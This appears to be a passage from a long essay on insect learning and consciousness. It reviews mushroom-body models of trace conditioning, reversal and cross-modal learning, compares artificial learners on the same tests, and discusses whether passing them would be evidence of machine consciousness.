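In bees, the reward signal involves octopamine, a chemical related to adrenaline. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* describes an experiment in which Hammer and Menzel paired an odour with an injection of octopamine instead of a sugar reward. When they injected it into the mushroom bodies or the antennal lobes, the bees later extended the proboscis in response to the odour.

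Researchers still don't know the exact rule by which the synapses change. *Beyond prediction error* (Webb, 2024) reviews 25 years of models and finds several rules in use. In some models, a synapse changes whenever its Kenyon cell is active and dopamine arrives. In others, the output neuron must also be active. In still others, dopamine signals the difference between the reward the insect expected and the reward it got. Models with quite different rules can produce similar behaviour, so a model's success shows that a circuit could learn in a certain way but is only weak evidence that the insect does.

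### What Peng and Chittka's model can do

Peng and Chittka (2017) based the model in *A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body* on known anatomy and did not tune it to reproduce particular behaviour. It has 100 projection neurons, 4,000 Kenyon cells and two output neurons, one for reward and one for punishment. For each odour, the program finds the 200 Kenyon cells with the strongest input and treats the rest as silent. After a reward or punishment, it changes the active synapses by a small fixed amount.

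The synapses onto the output neurons start with a strength of 0.2. Each reward lowers the active synapses onto one output neuron by 0.006, or 3% of their starting strength, and this raises the model's preference for the odour by three percentage points. Five rewards therefore produce a preference of about 15%, as long as the same Kenyon cells fire each time. With the same settings throughout, the model reproduced three results from honeybees:

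| Task | Training | What bees and the model do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative patterning | odours A and B each bring a reward, their mixture a punishment | respond to A and to B, but not to the mixture |
| Positive patterning | A and B each bring a punishment, their mixture a reward | respond only to the mixture |
| Peak shift | one odour brings a reward, a similar one a punishment | respond most to a new odour, slightly further from the punished one |

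Negative patterning looks difficult because an animal cannot solve it by adding up what it has learned about each odour. If A and B are each worth 1, the mixture should be worth 2, and the animal should like it best. The model avoids this problem because Kenyon cells with inputs from both odours get a stronger signal from the mixture and displace some of the cells that respond to A or B alone. The mixture therefore activates a partly different set of cells, which can acquire its own value. This is relevant to Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory as well as Birch's, because they count learning about compound stimuli as one of the five components of unlimited associative learning.

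When Peng and Chittka prevented learning at the synapses between projection neurons and Kenyon cells, peak shift almost disappeared from the model, although patterning slightly improved. Patterning got worse when they let more Kenyon cells fire, or connected each one to about half of the projection neurons. There seems to be a trade-off between telling similar odours apart and generalising from one to another. Real bees have two classes of Kenyon cell, and Peng and Chittka suggest that a mixture of the two might let bees do both.

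In *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* (2017), MaBouDi, Shimazaki and colleagues modelled a bee's odour pathway without the mushroom bodies. This simpler circuit solved positive patterning but not negative patterning. The result agrees with experiments suggesting that bees need their mushroom bodies for problems they cannot solve by adding up the parts of a stimulus.

None of these tasks is in Birch's cluster. The model updates its synapses once per trial, and no time passes within a trial, so an experimenter could not give it a trace conditioning task.

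### Reversal in later models

Peng and Chittka did not report a reversal experiment, but we can estimate from their equations how their model would perform in one. Suppose an odour is paired with reward ten times, which gives it a preference of 30%, and is then paired with punishment. Each punishment lowers the preference by four percentage points, so it becomes negative on the eighth trial. This estimate ignores changes in which Kenyon cells fire. A bee that reversed this quickly would meet Birch's standard.

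The model could not keep reversing indefinitely, because its synapses onto the output neurons only weaken. After about 34 rewards and 25 punishments with the same odour, they would reach zero and could support no more learning. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, faced the same problem in a model of the fly. According to Webb, they solved it by letting a synapse recover when its Kenyon cell is active but dopamine is low.

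Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body*, proposed another solution. Their model of the fly has six output neurons and six dopamine neurons, and updates each synapse as follows:

change in strength = *d* × (*k* + *w* − 1)

Here *d* is the dopamine signal, *k* is the activity of the Kenyon cell, *w* is the synapse's current strength, and 1 is its resting strength. Suppose a shock produces a *d* of −0.5, and *k* is 1 for active cells and 0 for silent ones. Two shocks with odour B reduce the strength of B's synapses from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the experimenter then pairs one shock with odour A, B's cells are silent during the shock, and their synapses recover from 0.25 to 0.625. This partly erases the memory of B, although the fly has not smelled B again.

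Other neurons in the model hold longer-lasting memories. Gkanias and colleagues compared each simulated neuron with recordings from real flies during five trials of training followed by a reversal. The short-term memory neurons behaved much like the real ones. According to the model, one long-term memory neuron should have responded more and more strongly to the punished odour, but the recordings did not show this, perhaps because the flies' earlier experiences had already affected that neuron. Across 92 experiments in which researchers had silenced or activated particular neurons, the model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.76 and accounted for about 58% of the variation. These comparisons provide much better evidence about how flies learn than a match with their behaviour alone would.

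Springer and Nawrot (2021), in *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning*, showed that a small circuit can also keep an old memory alongside a new one that opposes it. The circuit has two pathways, one for good outcomes and one for bad, which inhibit each other. More demanding learning seems to need feedback as well. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, automatically adjusted the connections of a simulated mushroom body until it could perform various tasks. Webb reports that second-order conditioning required loops among the output and dopamine neurons, while simple conditioning did not. Second-order conditioning is another component of unlimited associative learning, so separate models can now reproduce several of its five components.

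### Vision, and vision with smell

The same kind of circuit can learn from visual input. Ardin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory*, took a model of how flies learn odours and gave it views of the ground that desert ants travel over. The model learned routes from these views, and the researchers estimated that an ant's mushroom body could store hundreds of images. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025) used octopamine-dependent changes at the output synapses to simulate how bees learn to choose one visual pattern and reject another.

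Even learning an abstract rule may require only a simple neural circuit. Honeybees can learn a rule of "sameness", and Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, reproduced this with a model whose Kenyon cells respond less to a repeated stimulus. Lower total activity in these cells then indicates "same", whatever the stimulus is.

Joint learning about sights and smells is harder to model. According to *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* (2023), the mushroom body's circuits for vision are largely separate from those for smell, though they have a similar layout. If a model only placed two such circuits side by side, an odour would not call up a colour. The circuits would need a connection, such as the bridging neuron that Okray and colleagues found in flies. In a model of hawkmoths that Balkenius and others published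 in 2008, a reward strengthens the synapses of all the active Kenyon cells and weakens those of the silent ones. The output neuron then stores a template of the whole rewarded combination, and part of the combination can still produce a response. The model can remember combined cues this way without learning that one cue goes with the other.

### Learning across a gap with a fading trace

Webb describes a model by Wessnitzer and colleagues in which recently active synapses carry a chemical tag that fades exponentially. When dopamine arrives, it strengthens each synapse in proportion to how much of the tag is left. This tag is an eligibility trace. A simple version of the rule is:

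*e* = exp(−*g*/*τ*)

new *V* = old *V* + *α* × *e* × (1 − old *V*)

*V* is the strength of the association, from 0 to 1, and *α* is the learning rate. The trace, *e*, starts at 1 and fades over the gap, *g*, at a speed set by the decay constant, *τ*. For illustration, let the learning rate be 0.5, the decay constant 5 seconds and the gap 5 seconds. When the sugar arrives, the trace has fallen to exp(−1), or about 0.37. Each pairing then closes about 18% of the remaining distance to 1, whereas without a gap it closes 50%:

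| Pairings | No gap | Gap of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The rule therefore produces learning from a single pairing, and the learning is slower when there is a gap between the stimuli and weaker as the gap gets longer. Trace conditioning in insects has all these features, and none requires the animal to be aware of anything.

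The rule also predicts that trace conditioning will eventually catch up with delay conditioning, as it did in flies, but in honeybees it levelled off below delay conditioning. A small change to the rule would produce the honeybee result. If each pairing moved *V* towards *e* instead of towards 1, the association could never exceed 0.37. Because a model of this kind is easy to fit to either species, a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right.

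There is some direct evidence that such traces exist. Dylla and colleagues describe an experiment on locusts by Cassenaer and Laurent, who applied octopamine one second after a Kenyon cell and an output neuron had fired together. The octopamine changed only the synapses between cells that had just fired together. But bees and flies can learn across gaps much longer than one second.

It is unclear what the trace consists of. Drew and Abbott proposed that neurons keep firing after the stimulus ends, but Kenyon cells respond too briefly for this. In Yarali and colleagues' model of the fly, calcium lingers in the Kenyon cells and acts together with the shock signal on an enzyme of the same family as Rutabaga. When the simulated calcium took 10 seconds to decay instead of one, the model could learn across longer gaps. But real flies can learn across a gap without Rutabaga, so if the model is right,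 a different enzyme must be involved.

### Does a sufficient mechanism rule out experience?

Before such models existed, someone might have thought that bees had a 90% chance of mastering negative patterning if they were conscious and a 30% chance if they were not. If she had initially given bees a 10% probability of being conscious, learning that they could master it would have raised that to 25%. Peng and Chittka's model gives her a reason to raise the 30%. If she now thinks that an unconscious bee would also have a 90% chance, the bees' success is no longer evidence either way, and she should return to 10%.

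The model removes one reason to believe that bees are conscious, but it is not a reason for her to put the probability below 0.1. Two of the modellers, Lars Chittka and Andrew Barron, have argued that insects have experiences.

A complete neural mechanism for learning does not rule out experience, since human learning has a neural mechanism too. A more ambitious sceptic might object that such a mechanism leaves experience with no role. But if experience is something that neurons do, a complete account of the neurons already includes it, even without mentioning it. If it is instead something extra that has no effects, it will also be missing from the account of humans.

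A better reply for the sceptic is that people know from their own case that they have experiences and can tell each other about them, and finding a mechanism doesn't remove this evidence. For bees, the learning was much of the evidence, so explaining it without experience leaves much less. This seems right, so the comparison with humans leaves open the possibility that bees are conscious but gives us no reason to believe that they are.

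To restore the evidence, Birch would need to show that bees learn by something like the process that awareness affects in people. Patients with damage to the hippocampus fail to learn across a gap, which suggests that people do not rely only on a fading tag in each synapse. If bees do rely only on such a tag, they solve the same problem differently, and the human experiments are weak evidence about them. If bees instead hold the odour in a form that many parts of the brain can use, the human evidence is more relevant. Knowing the mechanism could therefore count for or against consciousness.

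The present models also raise doubts about whether one kind of processing helps with every ability in the cluster, as Browning and Birch hoped. The models explain learning across a gap by a fading tag, and reversal by the recovery or replacement of old memories. The work on flies explains cross-modal memory by a bridging neuron. If these mechanisms are separate, there may be no common process. However, modellers usually work on one task at a time, so they may have produced separate explanations for abilities that share a mechanism in the insect.

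### What the models leave unexplained

A finding is not evidence of consciousness just because no model explains it. Learning "same" and "different" might have seemed to require abstract thought until researchers found that Kenyon cells whose responses weaken with repeated stimulation could be enough. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities*, argue more generally that evolution could produce advanced cognition by adjusting how quickly animals form and lose associations, and how they combine elements into larger units. But the argument from simple circuits is weakest for the findings that no model explains.

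The model's clearest omission is timing. In the worked example, an association of about 0.5 could result from one pairing without a gap or three or four pairings with a gap, and the synapse does not record which occurred. An insect that learned this way would respond as soon as it smelled the odour, as Szyszka's honeybees generally did, but it could not time a reward, which Boisvert and Sherry's bumblebees seemed to do. A modeller could add a series of cells that each become active at a different time after the odour, so that the sugar would strengthen the ones active when it arrived. This larger circuit would still not obviously need awareness, but its behaviour would be closer to the full trace conditioning that researchers have linked to awareness in people.

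A fixed decay constant also does not explain why practice with a short interval helps honeybees learn a longer one. Dylla and colleagues suggest that practice might make the trace last longer, but the simple rule does not allow for this.

The models above also fail to explain how bees transfer shape between senses. When a bee learns by touch that cubes contain sugar, the synapses of cells that respond to touch change. Seeing a cube activates other cells, whose synapses did not change in training, so the models predict no preference. Earlier experience might have linked the look of shapes to their feel. In Lotem and Halpern's theory, an association lasts only if the animal meets the paired elements often enough to outpace forgetting. With their example settings, meeting the pair every five minutes creates a permanent link in 30 to 40 minutes, but meeting it once an hour never does. A bee that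 often saw and felt edges in the nest might form such a link. However, the theory describes associations in general, not neurons, and it does not show that the bees had the necessary experience.

The effects of distraction would provide a more exacting test. In Alamia and colleagues' model, a distractor changes how fast the traces fade. Suppose that in the worked example it halves the decay constant. After three pairings, the associations would be:

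| Gap | Undistracted (*τ* = 5 s) | Distracted (*τ* = 2.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 second | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 seconds | 0.46 | 0.19 |

If faster fading explains why a distractor impairs learning, the impairment should grow steadily as the gap lengthens from zero to five seconds. If the impairment were as large with a one-second gap as with a five-second one, faster fading could not be the whole explanation.

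Faster fading also does not easily explain why flashes disrupted reversal in the 2026 experiment even when there was no gap between the odour and the sugar. Kenyon cells respond mainly when an odour begins, so a bee that smells an odour for five seconds before the sugar arrives may still depend on a fading trace. If so, the flashes should also have impaired ordinary delay conditioning, but Alamia and colleagues did not detect this in 2023.

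## How artificial learners perform on the three tests

Engineers have built many learners that are not modelled on insect brains, and some can take versions of Birch's tests. A few lines of code can produce rapid reversal learning or partial trace conditioning. Timing a gap requires a better memory. Recognising by sight something known only by touch requires a link between the two senses, which engineers usually create by training a system on huge numbers of matched examples.

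### Predicting across a gap

Simple mushroom-body models change their synapses once per pairing. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, a program instead revises a prediction at every time step. The sooner the US is due, the larger the prediction. If each step of delay reduces it by 10%, a puff of air one step away counts as 1, a puff two steps away as 0.9, and a puff ten steps away as 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A correct prediction therefore rises during the gap and peaks just before the puff. This comes close to full trace conditioning, because a program that had learned only that a puff follows the tone would not raise its prediction during the gap.

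At each step, the program compares its prediction, *V*, with what happened next:

error = *US* + 0.9 × next *V* − current *V*

*US* is 1 if the puff has just arrived and 0 otherwise. The program then changes the current prediction by a fraction of the error, say half. The first trial raises the prediction for the last moment before the puff from 0 to 0.5. The second trial raises the prediction for the moment before that to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. Over many trials, the prediction spreads back to the tone.

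This works only if the program can distinguish moments within the gap, but it receives no signal in that time. If its only input is a flag that is on while the tone sounds, an eligibility trace would still let the puff strengthen the response to the tone. Suppose the tone lasts one step, nine silent steps follow, and the trace fades by 19% per step. The prediction then settles at 0.81⁹, or about 0.15, during the tone and is zero throughout the gap. Such a program could pass a test of partial trace conditioning, but it could not time a blink to the puff.

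### Benchmarks from the eyeblink laboratory

Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues (2020), in *From Eye-blinks to State Construction*, turned this problem into a benchmark. A simulated tone lasted four steps, and the puff began an average of 10, 20 or 30 steps after the tone began. The interval varied from trial to trial, and ten irrelevant signals turned on and off.

The researchers compared two ways to fill the gap. In one, the designer supplies a fading trace of the tone and divides it into stages, so that a different input is active early and late in the gap. In the other, a recurrent network, which receives its own previous activity as an input, has to learn what to remember. Here is how well the main methods predicted the puff:

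| Memory | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for the tone only | poorly | poorly | poorly |
| Fading trace supplied by the designer | well | well | well |
| Gated recurrent network, trained on the last 40 steps | well | well | poorly |
| Gated recurrent network, trained by the exact method | well | well | well |

"Gated" networks can learn when to store and when to discard information. Researchers usually train them by keeping a record of recent steps and working backwards through it to find which earlier changes would have improved the prediction. If the record is too short to include the tone, it is hard to train the network to connect the tone with the puff. The exact method, real-time recurrent learning, needs no such record because it continuously tracks how each connection has affected the memory. But for an ordinary recurrent network, the computation this method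 requires grows with the fourth power of the number of memory units, so doubling the units multiplies the computation by 16.

The designer's traces did well because the designer had already done the hard part by matching the rate of fading to the expected interval. They failed on a second benchmark, in which eight signals were presented at once, each on or off, and only certain combinations predicted the US. The traces represented each signal separately, so they could not pick out a combination. The recurrent networks could, but none predicted accurately when the interval averaged 20 steps or more. They also needed thousands of trials, whereas animals learn eyeblink conditioning in a few hundred, as Rafiee and colleagues point out. A honeybee can associate an odour with later sugar after one pairing, though that is only the partial form.

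Later researchers have made exact training computationally practical by restricting how the memory units interact. Javed, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks*, trained units in small independent groups and froze them before adding more. They tested these networks on a version of the combined benchmark in which ten of 20 patterns predicted a US 24 to 36 steps later. With about 4,000 arithmetic operations per step, the new networks outperformed ordinary ones trained on a short record. An ordinary network did almost as well with about seven times as much computation.

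*Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, White and colleagues, 2024) introduces units that each store two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. At every step the arrow turns by a fixed angle and shrinks slightly. An arrow that turns 12 degrees and shrinks by 2% per step will, after 15 steps, point the opposite way at about 74% of its original length. Several arrows turning at different speeds therefore indicate how long ago the tone sounded, and the network learns the speeds. On the trace conditioning benchmark, these units made smaller errors than a standard gated network given the same amount of computation.

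In *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026) have since used the same kind of unit in agents that choose actions and learn from each experience as it arrives. The agents kept performing well on a memory test as it grew from 2 to 128 steps, while the performance of networks trained only one step back collapsed. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) instead keeps the one-step training, which needs little compute, and redesigns the unit to suit it.

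Other researchers study timing separately. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes an agent with a recurrent memory that had to mark every fourth frame of a video, earning a point for each correct frame and losing one for each wrong frame. The task requires a sense of interval, but unlike trace conditioning, it has no signal that starts the interval and then disappears. *Chronocooked* (2026) is a benchmark for interval timing in such agents.

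Large language models are harder to test. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that classical conditioning is a prediction problem, which the kind of training used for language models can address. But a language model has access to its whole prompt at once. If line 3 mentions a tone and line 20 a puff of air, the tone is still in the input when the puff arrives, so the experiment resembles delay conditioning more than trace conditioning. A fairer test would delete the tone from the prompt before the puff and let the model keep only notes or a memory of fixed size.

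### Seven rounds after the swap

A reversal makes much smaller demands. Take a program that stores one value for each of two options, A and B, and updates both after every round:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (payoff − old value)

If A has always paid 1 and B has always paid 0, the values settle at 1 and 0. Then the experimenter swaps the payoffs:

| Rounds after the swap | Value of A | Value of B |
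|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The program changes its preference after seven rounds, or after one if we raise its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.6. An even simpler program follows the win-stay, lose-shift rule, so it needs to remember only its last choice and whether that choice was rewarded. Both programs are faster than bumblebees, which took roughly 20 to 80 choices to reverse a colour rule.

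The example assumes that the program learns what reward each option would have given. A forager usually learns only about the flower it visits. If the program updates only the option it chooses, and always chooses the one with the higher value, A's value will fall towards 0 but never drop below B's, so the program will keep choosing A forever. To switch to B, it needs some tendency to explore. Bees need this too, since six of Raine and Chittka's bumblebees never tried the newly rewarded colour.

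People do much better than the seven-round program when the outcomes are certain. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), humans and macaques chose between an option that was always rewarded and one that never was, and the two options swapped roles repeatedly. Humans switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. After a swap, a person typically made one error and then chose correctly, as the win-stay, lose-shift program would.

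### Agents that learn how to learn

The seven-round program takes as long to learn its hundredth reversal as its first, provided each phase is long enough for its values to settle. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built agents that get better at a whole family of problems. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights of a recurrent network over thousands of short episodes, each with a new problem. The network's inputs include its last action and the resulting reward. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, but the agent can still learn within an episode because the network's changing activity keeps a record of which actions have brought rewards so far.

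In one experiment, the agents chose between two options whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 100%. These chances jumped often in some episodes and rarely in others. The trained agent lost less reward than a program like the one above, even when that program used the best single learning rate for the task, 0.5. When the researchers fitted the simple learning rule to the agent's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the episodes with more frequent changes. The agent had therefore learned how quickly to abandon old information, which is close to what Travers and colleagues used arrows to test in people.

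In another experiment, modelled on Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys, the agent saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which brought a reward throughout the episode. Successful agents chose correctly from the second trial on, whichever picture they had tried first. But only 43% of training runs with the best settings reached this level. Fast learning also depends on training that suits the task. An agent trained on options whose chances of reward were linked did worse when the chances were independent, because it had learned to treat a poor result from one option as evidence that the other was better.

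Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that dopamine similarly trains the brain's prefrontal cortex to learn quickly, without waiting for slow changes in its synapses. More generally, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a network trained this way can approximate the best strategy for its family of problems, if the network is flexible enough and training succeeds.

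### Language models and reversed rewards

A language model's weights are also normally fixed while it reads a prompt. If the prompt lists past choices and their rewards, the model can adapt only by processing that list. Researchers have found both fast reversals and failures to reverse.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested people and language models on a task in which the correct responses to several stimuli changed together without warning. Both got almost nothing right on the first trial after the change, as expected if they had learned the old rule. In some sessions, they then responded correctly to stimuli they had not yet seen under the new rule, so they had inferred from a single error that the other correct responses had changed too. In other sessions, they relearned the responses gradually. The researchers sorted sessions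 by accuracy on the trial after the first error, so a few lucky guesses may have counted as inference. Still, the sessions classed as inference show a more demanding kind of reversal than swapping two options.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a reversal task. For 50 trials, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds swapped. Although Centaur's training data had included a similar task with several reversals, it moved away from the old option only weakly on average, and some runs showed no reversal at all.

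One possible reason is too little exploration. The old option still gave a reward one time in five after the swap, so a learner that had rarely tried the other option, and valued it at close to zero, could go on preferring the old one indefinitely. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found this kind of persistence in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models switched after only 1 to 10% of losses under the least random settings.

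However, the odds in that experiment never changed, so staying with the better option was correct, and the models collected nearly as much reward as possible. Persistence made less sense in another condition, where both options gave a reward 25% of the time and most runs still settled on one of them. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first, and stronger models have since replaced all three. These results are a reason to test reversal in current models, but they do not show that current models would fail.

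In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player has to discover a sorting rule that changes without notice, so even a perfect player makes one perseverative error after each change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that a language model made more perseverative errors than errors of other kinds. The number of perseverative errors beyond the first after each change would be a better measure of inflexibility.

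### One space for several senses

Modern systems connect images, text and sound by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a shared space. *Cross-modal Embeddings for Video and Audio Retrieval* (2018) describes a simple version. One network processes the images from a video, another processes its soundtrack, and training brings the two embeddings close together. Videos with similar content also end up close together, so a tennis match lies nearer to a football match than to a maths lesson.

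For example, suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a bark (0.6, 0.8) and a car horn (−0.6, 0.8). We can measure similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The photograph's similarity to the bark is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and its similarity to the horn is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A program that had earned rewards for choosing barks over horns could therefore choose a picture of a dog over one of a car without any visual training.

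The system does not need examples of every pair of senses. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) linked images, text, sound, depth, heat and motion-sensor readings, using only training data that paired images with one of the other types. The trained system could also match sounds to text, though it had never trained on the two together. *Fusion Embedding* (Tonmoy and Hoque, 2026) added sound to an existing system for text, images and video by matching sounds only to text. The system could then find images that went with a sound, without training on sounds paired with images.

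Bumblebees do something similar when they learn by touch that cubes contain sugar and then choose cubes by sight. However, a bark does not reveal the shape of a dog, so the system has to learn from examples that the two go together, whereas a cube's edges can be both felt and seen. The bees may have learned something about edges in the nest, but they did not have a vast collection of labelled examples. A closer test would train a system on photographs and touch-sensor recordings of many objects, leaving out cubes and spheres. The system would then learn by touch which of these two shapes brought a reward and have to choose between them by sight.

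Birch's own candidate, associating stimuli across senses, can be much easier for a program. Suppose the blue flower has sugar after a lemon scent, and the yellow flower has sugar after a mint scent. A program that adds a value for the scent to a value for the colour cannot learn this. Lemon-blue and mint-yellow would both have to score higher than lemon-yellow and mint-blue, but adding the values always gives the two pairs the same total. A program that keeps a separate value for each of the four combinations solves the problem immediately.

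The program also does not need to treat scents and colours as signals from different senses. In the combined benchmark by Rafiee and colleagues, we could relabel half of the signals as odours and half as colours without changing what the program does, but an insect needs a connection between its circuits for smell and vision.

### What each test requires

These are the simplest programs that could pass each test:

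| Test | Simplest program | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial trace conditioning | one fading number per signal | a brief record of the signal |
| Full trace conditioning | several records that change at different rates | memory that indicates elapsed time |
| Rapid reversal | win-stay, lose-shift | the last choice and its result |
| Arbitrary pairs across senses | a table with four values | a separate value for each combination |
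| Recognition across senses | a shared code for both senses | transfer from one sense to the other |

None of the systems described above took all three of Birch's tests under matched conditions. The combined benchmark comes closest, since it requires a learner to bridge a gap and recognise combinations but includes no reversal. Comparing scores from separate studies would be misleading, because some systems learned by changing their weights over millions of steps and others adapted within a prompt after long training on other material.

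A matched test could train one recurrent network on a wide range of short learning problems, then freeze its weights. In new episodes, the network would have to learn the length of a gap, a reversed rule and an arbitrary pairing of signals, each in the same number of trials. A delay task of equal difficulty would be the control. Researchers could then disable parts of the network's memory to see whether the three abilities failed together while delay learning remained intact. If so, a shared memory would be enough to produce the pattern that Birch predicts for masking.

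## Whether passing the tests is evidence of consciousness in a machine

Suppose a recurrent network learns to time a gap, reverse a rule and pair a sound with a picture, then loses all three abilities when an engineer disables part of its memory. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that if this pattern would be evidence of consciousness in a bee, it should be in a machine too, as long as nobody built the machine to pass the tests. Birch is more doubtful, and in 2023 he and the philosopher Kristin Andrews warned that behavioural signs of consciousness lose their value as evidence in systems trained on human data. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of colleagues, including Birch, instead examine how a system works internally.

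### The case for parity

Neither a bee nor a program can give a report that we can take at face value, so researchers have to start from what consciousness does in people. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, lists eight desiderata and holds that the more of them a test satisfies, the stronger the evidence it provides. He later argued that the best animal tests, including Birch's, also work for machines.

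An obvious objection is that anyone can write a program that does trace conditioning and little else. Dung accepts this and thinks passing a test is good evidence only if the machine's design was not tailored to the test. He calls this restriction the naturalness constraint. He compares a tailored program to an ad hoc hypothesis, which a scientist has adjusted to fit a known result. Scientists usually give a theory less credit for fitting old results this way than for predicting new ones.

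A program built to pass the tests will almost certainly do so whether or not it is conscious, so its success has a likelihood ratio of about 1. We might expect a machine that wasn't built to pass them to do so 60% of the time if it is conscious and 20% of the time if it is not, which gives a ratio of 3.

On Dung's account, two identical machines are equally natural even if their designers had different aims. A machine can be ad hoc because its training task happens to closely resemble the test, or because engineers trained it to pass several tests at once. Most of the learners that pass versions of Birch's tests are therefore poor candidates. For example, Rafiee and colleagues trained networks on a benchmark taken from eyeblink conditioning, and Wang and colleagues trained agents on thousands of episodes of choosing between two options.

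A robot trained to sort parcels might be a better candidate. Suppose engineers discover that it can learn across a gap, although they did not aim for this. The job may still explain the ability. If a conveyor belt carries parcels out of the camera's view before they reach the robot's arm, a robot that could not connect events several seconds apart would sort badly. An unconscious robot would then need the ability as much as a conscious one, so the likelihood ratio would fall back towards 1. Dung's constraint rules out tailoring to the test as an explanation, but not the demands of ordinary work.

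### Imitating people and installing abilities

A language model learns from human writing, including descriptions of pain, grief and the taste of coffee. Developers then reward it for replies that people like. If it writes that it is lonely, this training can explain the sentence whether or not the model feels anything. Birch and Andrews call this the gaming problem, and it can arise without the model intending to deceive. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, discusses a similar argument about mimicry. A hoverfly has yellow and black stripes like a wasp's because birds avoid wasps, so its stripes are not evidence that it can sting.

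Birch still thinks chatbots mislead people in this way. In a 2025 essay he describes a "persistent interlocutor illusion", the impression that a chatbot's replies come from one continuing companion when they are produced by separate bursts of computation. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a blog post replying to the essay, points out that people can attribute consciousness to chatbots for bad reasons and still be right. In *What if AI becomes conscious?* (2025), Birch himself argues that we should not be too quick to dismiss conscious AI, but that we are not ready for it conceptually or socially.

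A language model might pass Birch's learning tests by imitating people, although the tests seem safer than conversation because they do not ask the subject to describe any experience. The model may have read about reversal experiments and how people perform in them. Centaur's developers trained it on people's choices in psychology experiments, so if it reversed a rule at human speed, imitation would be the obvious explanation. Masking has the same problem, because a model told that a word appeared for 17 milliseconds might use what it has read about masking to answer as a volunteer would.

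One remedy, proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider, is to keep an AI from learning about consciousness before questioning it on the subject. The AI would need to know enough language to understand the questions but not enough to work out how a person would answer, and it is unclear whether anyone could find that balance. Birch's tests make it easier to control what the system learns, because an experimenter can give them to a small reinforcement-learning agent that has never encountered human data.

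Even if an artificial agent doesn't imitate anyone, its designers can build in each ability directly. A programmer could combine a stored number that fades over time for partial trace conditioning, a win-stay, lose-shift rule for reversal learning, and a table of four values for learning about pairs of stimuli from different senses. The program would have a simple version of Birch's cluster, but deleting the table would leave the other two abilities intact. Several abilities are supposed to be better evidence than one because consciousness would explain why they occur together, but in this program they occur together because the programmer included all three.

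Removing human data from a machine's training prevents it from passing the tests by imitating humans, but its designers could still build in the tested abilities. To detect this, researchers have to find out whether the abilities depend on something in common.

### Evidence from the architecture

In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. The properties from global workspace theory include a workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to specialised modules. The more of the 14 properties a system had, the better a candidate for consciousness they considered it. They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. In 2025 many of the same researchers published a further account of how to derive such indicators and look for them in AI.

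An architecture is harder to fake than a conversation, because a model does not acquire a workspace just by writing as if it had one. The blog reply to Birch agrees that tests of AI consciousness should include architectural indicators. However, engineers can deliberately install a workspace, just as they can install a reversal rule. Birch's question about how global a workspace must be also applies to machines.

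The gaming problem makes behaviour less useful as evidence in language models. Researchers who look at architecture instead need a theory of consciousness to decide which features matter, and Birch's approach to animals was meant to avoid relying on such theories.

Butlin, Long and colleagues also adopt a working assumption called computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, agrees with Birch's scepticism about today's language models but disputes his reasons for taking future AI sentience seriously. He calls the appeal to computational functionalism question-begging. Someone who doubts that a computer could have feelings will not accept the premise that the right program would be enough.

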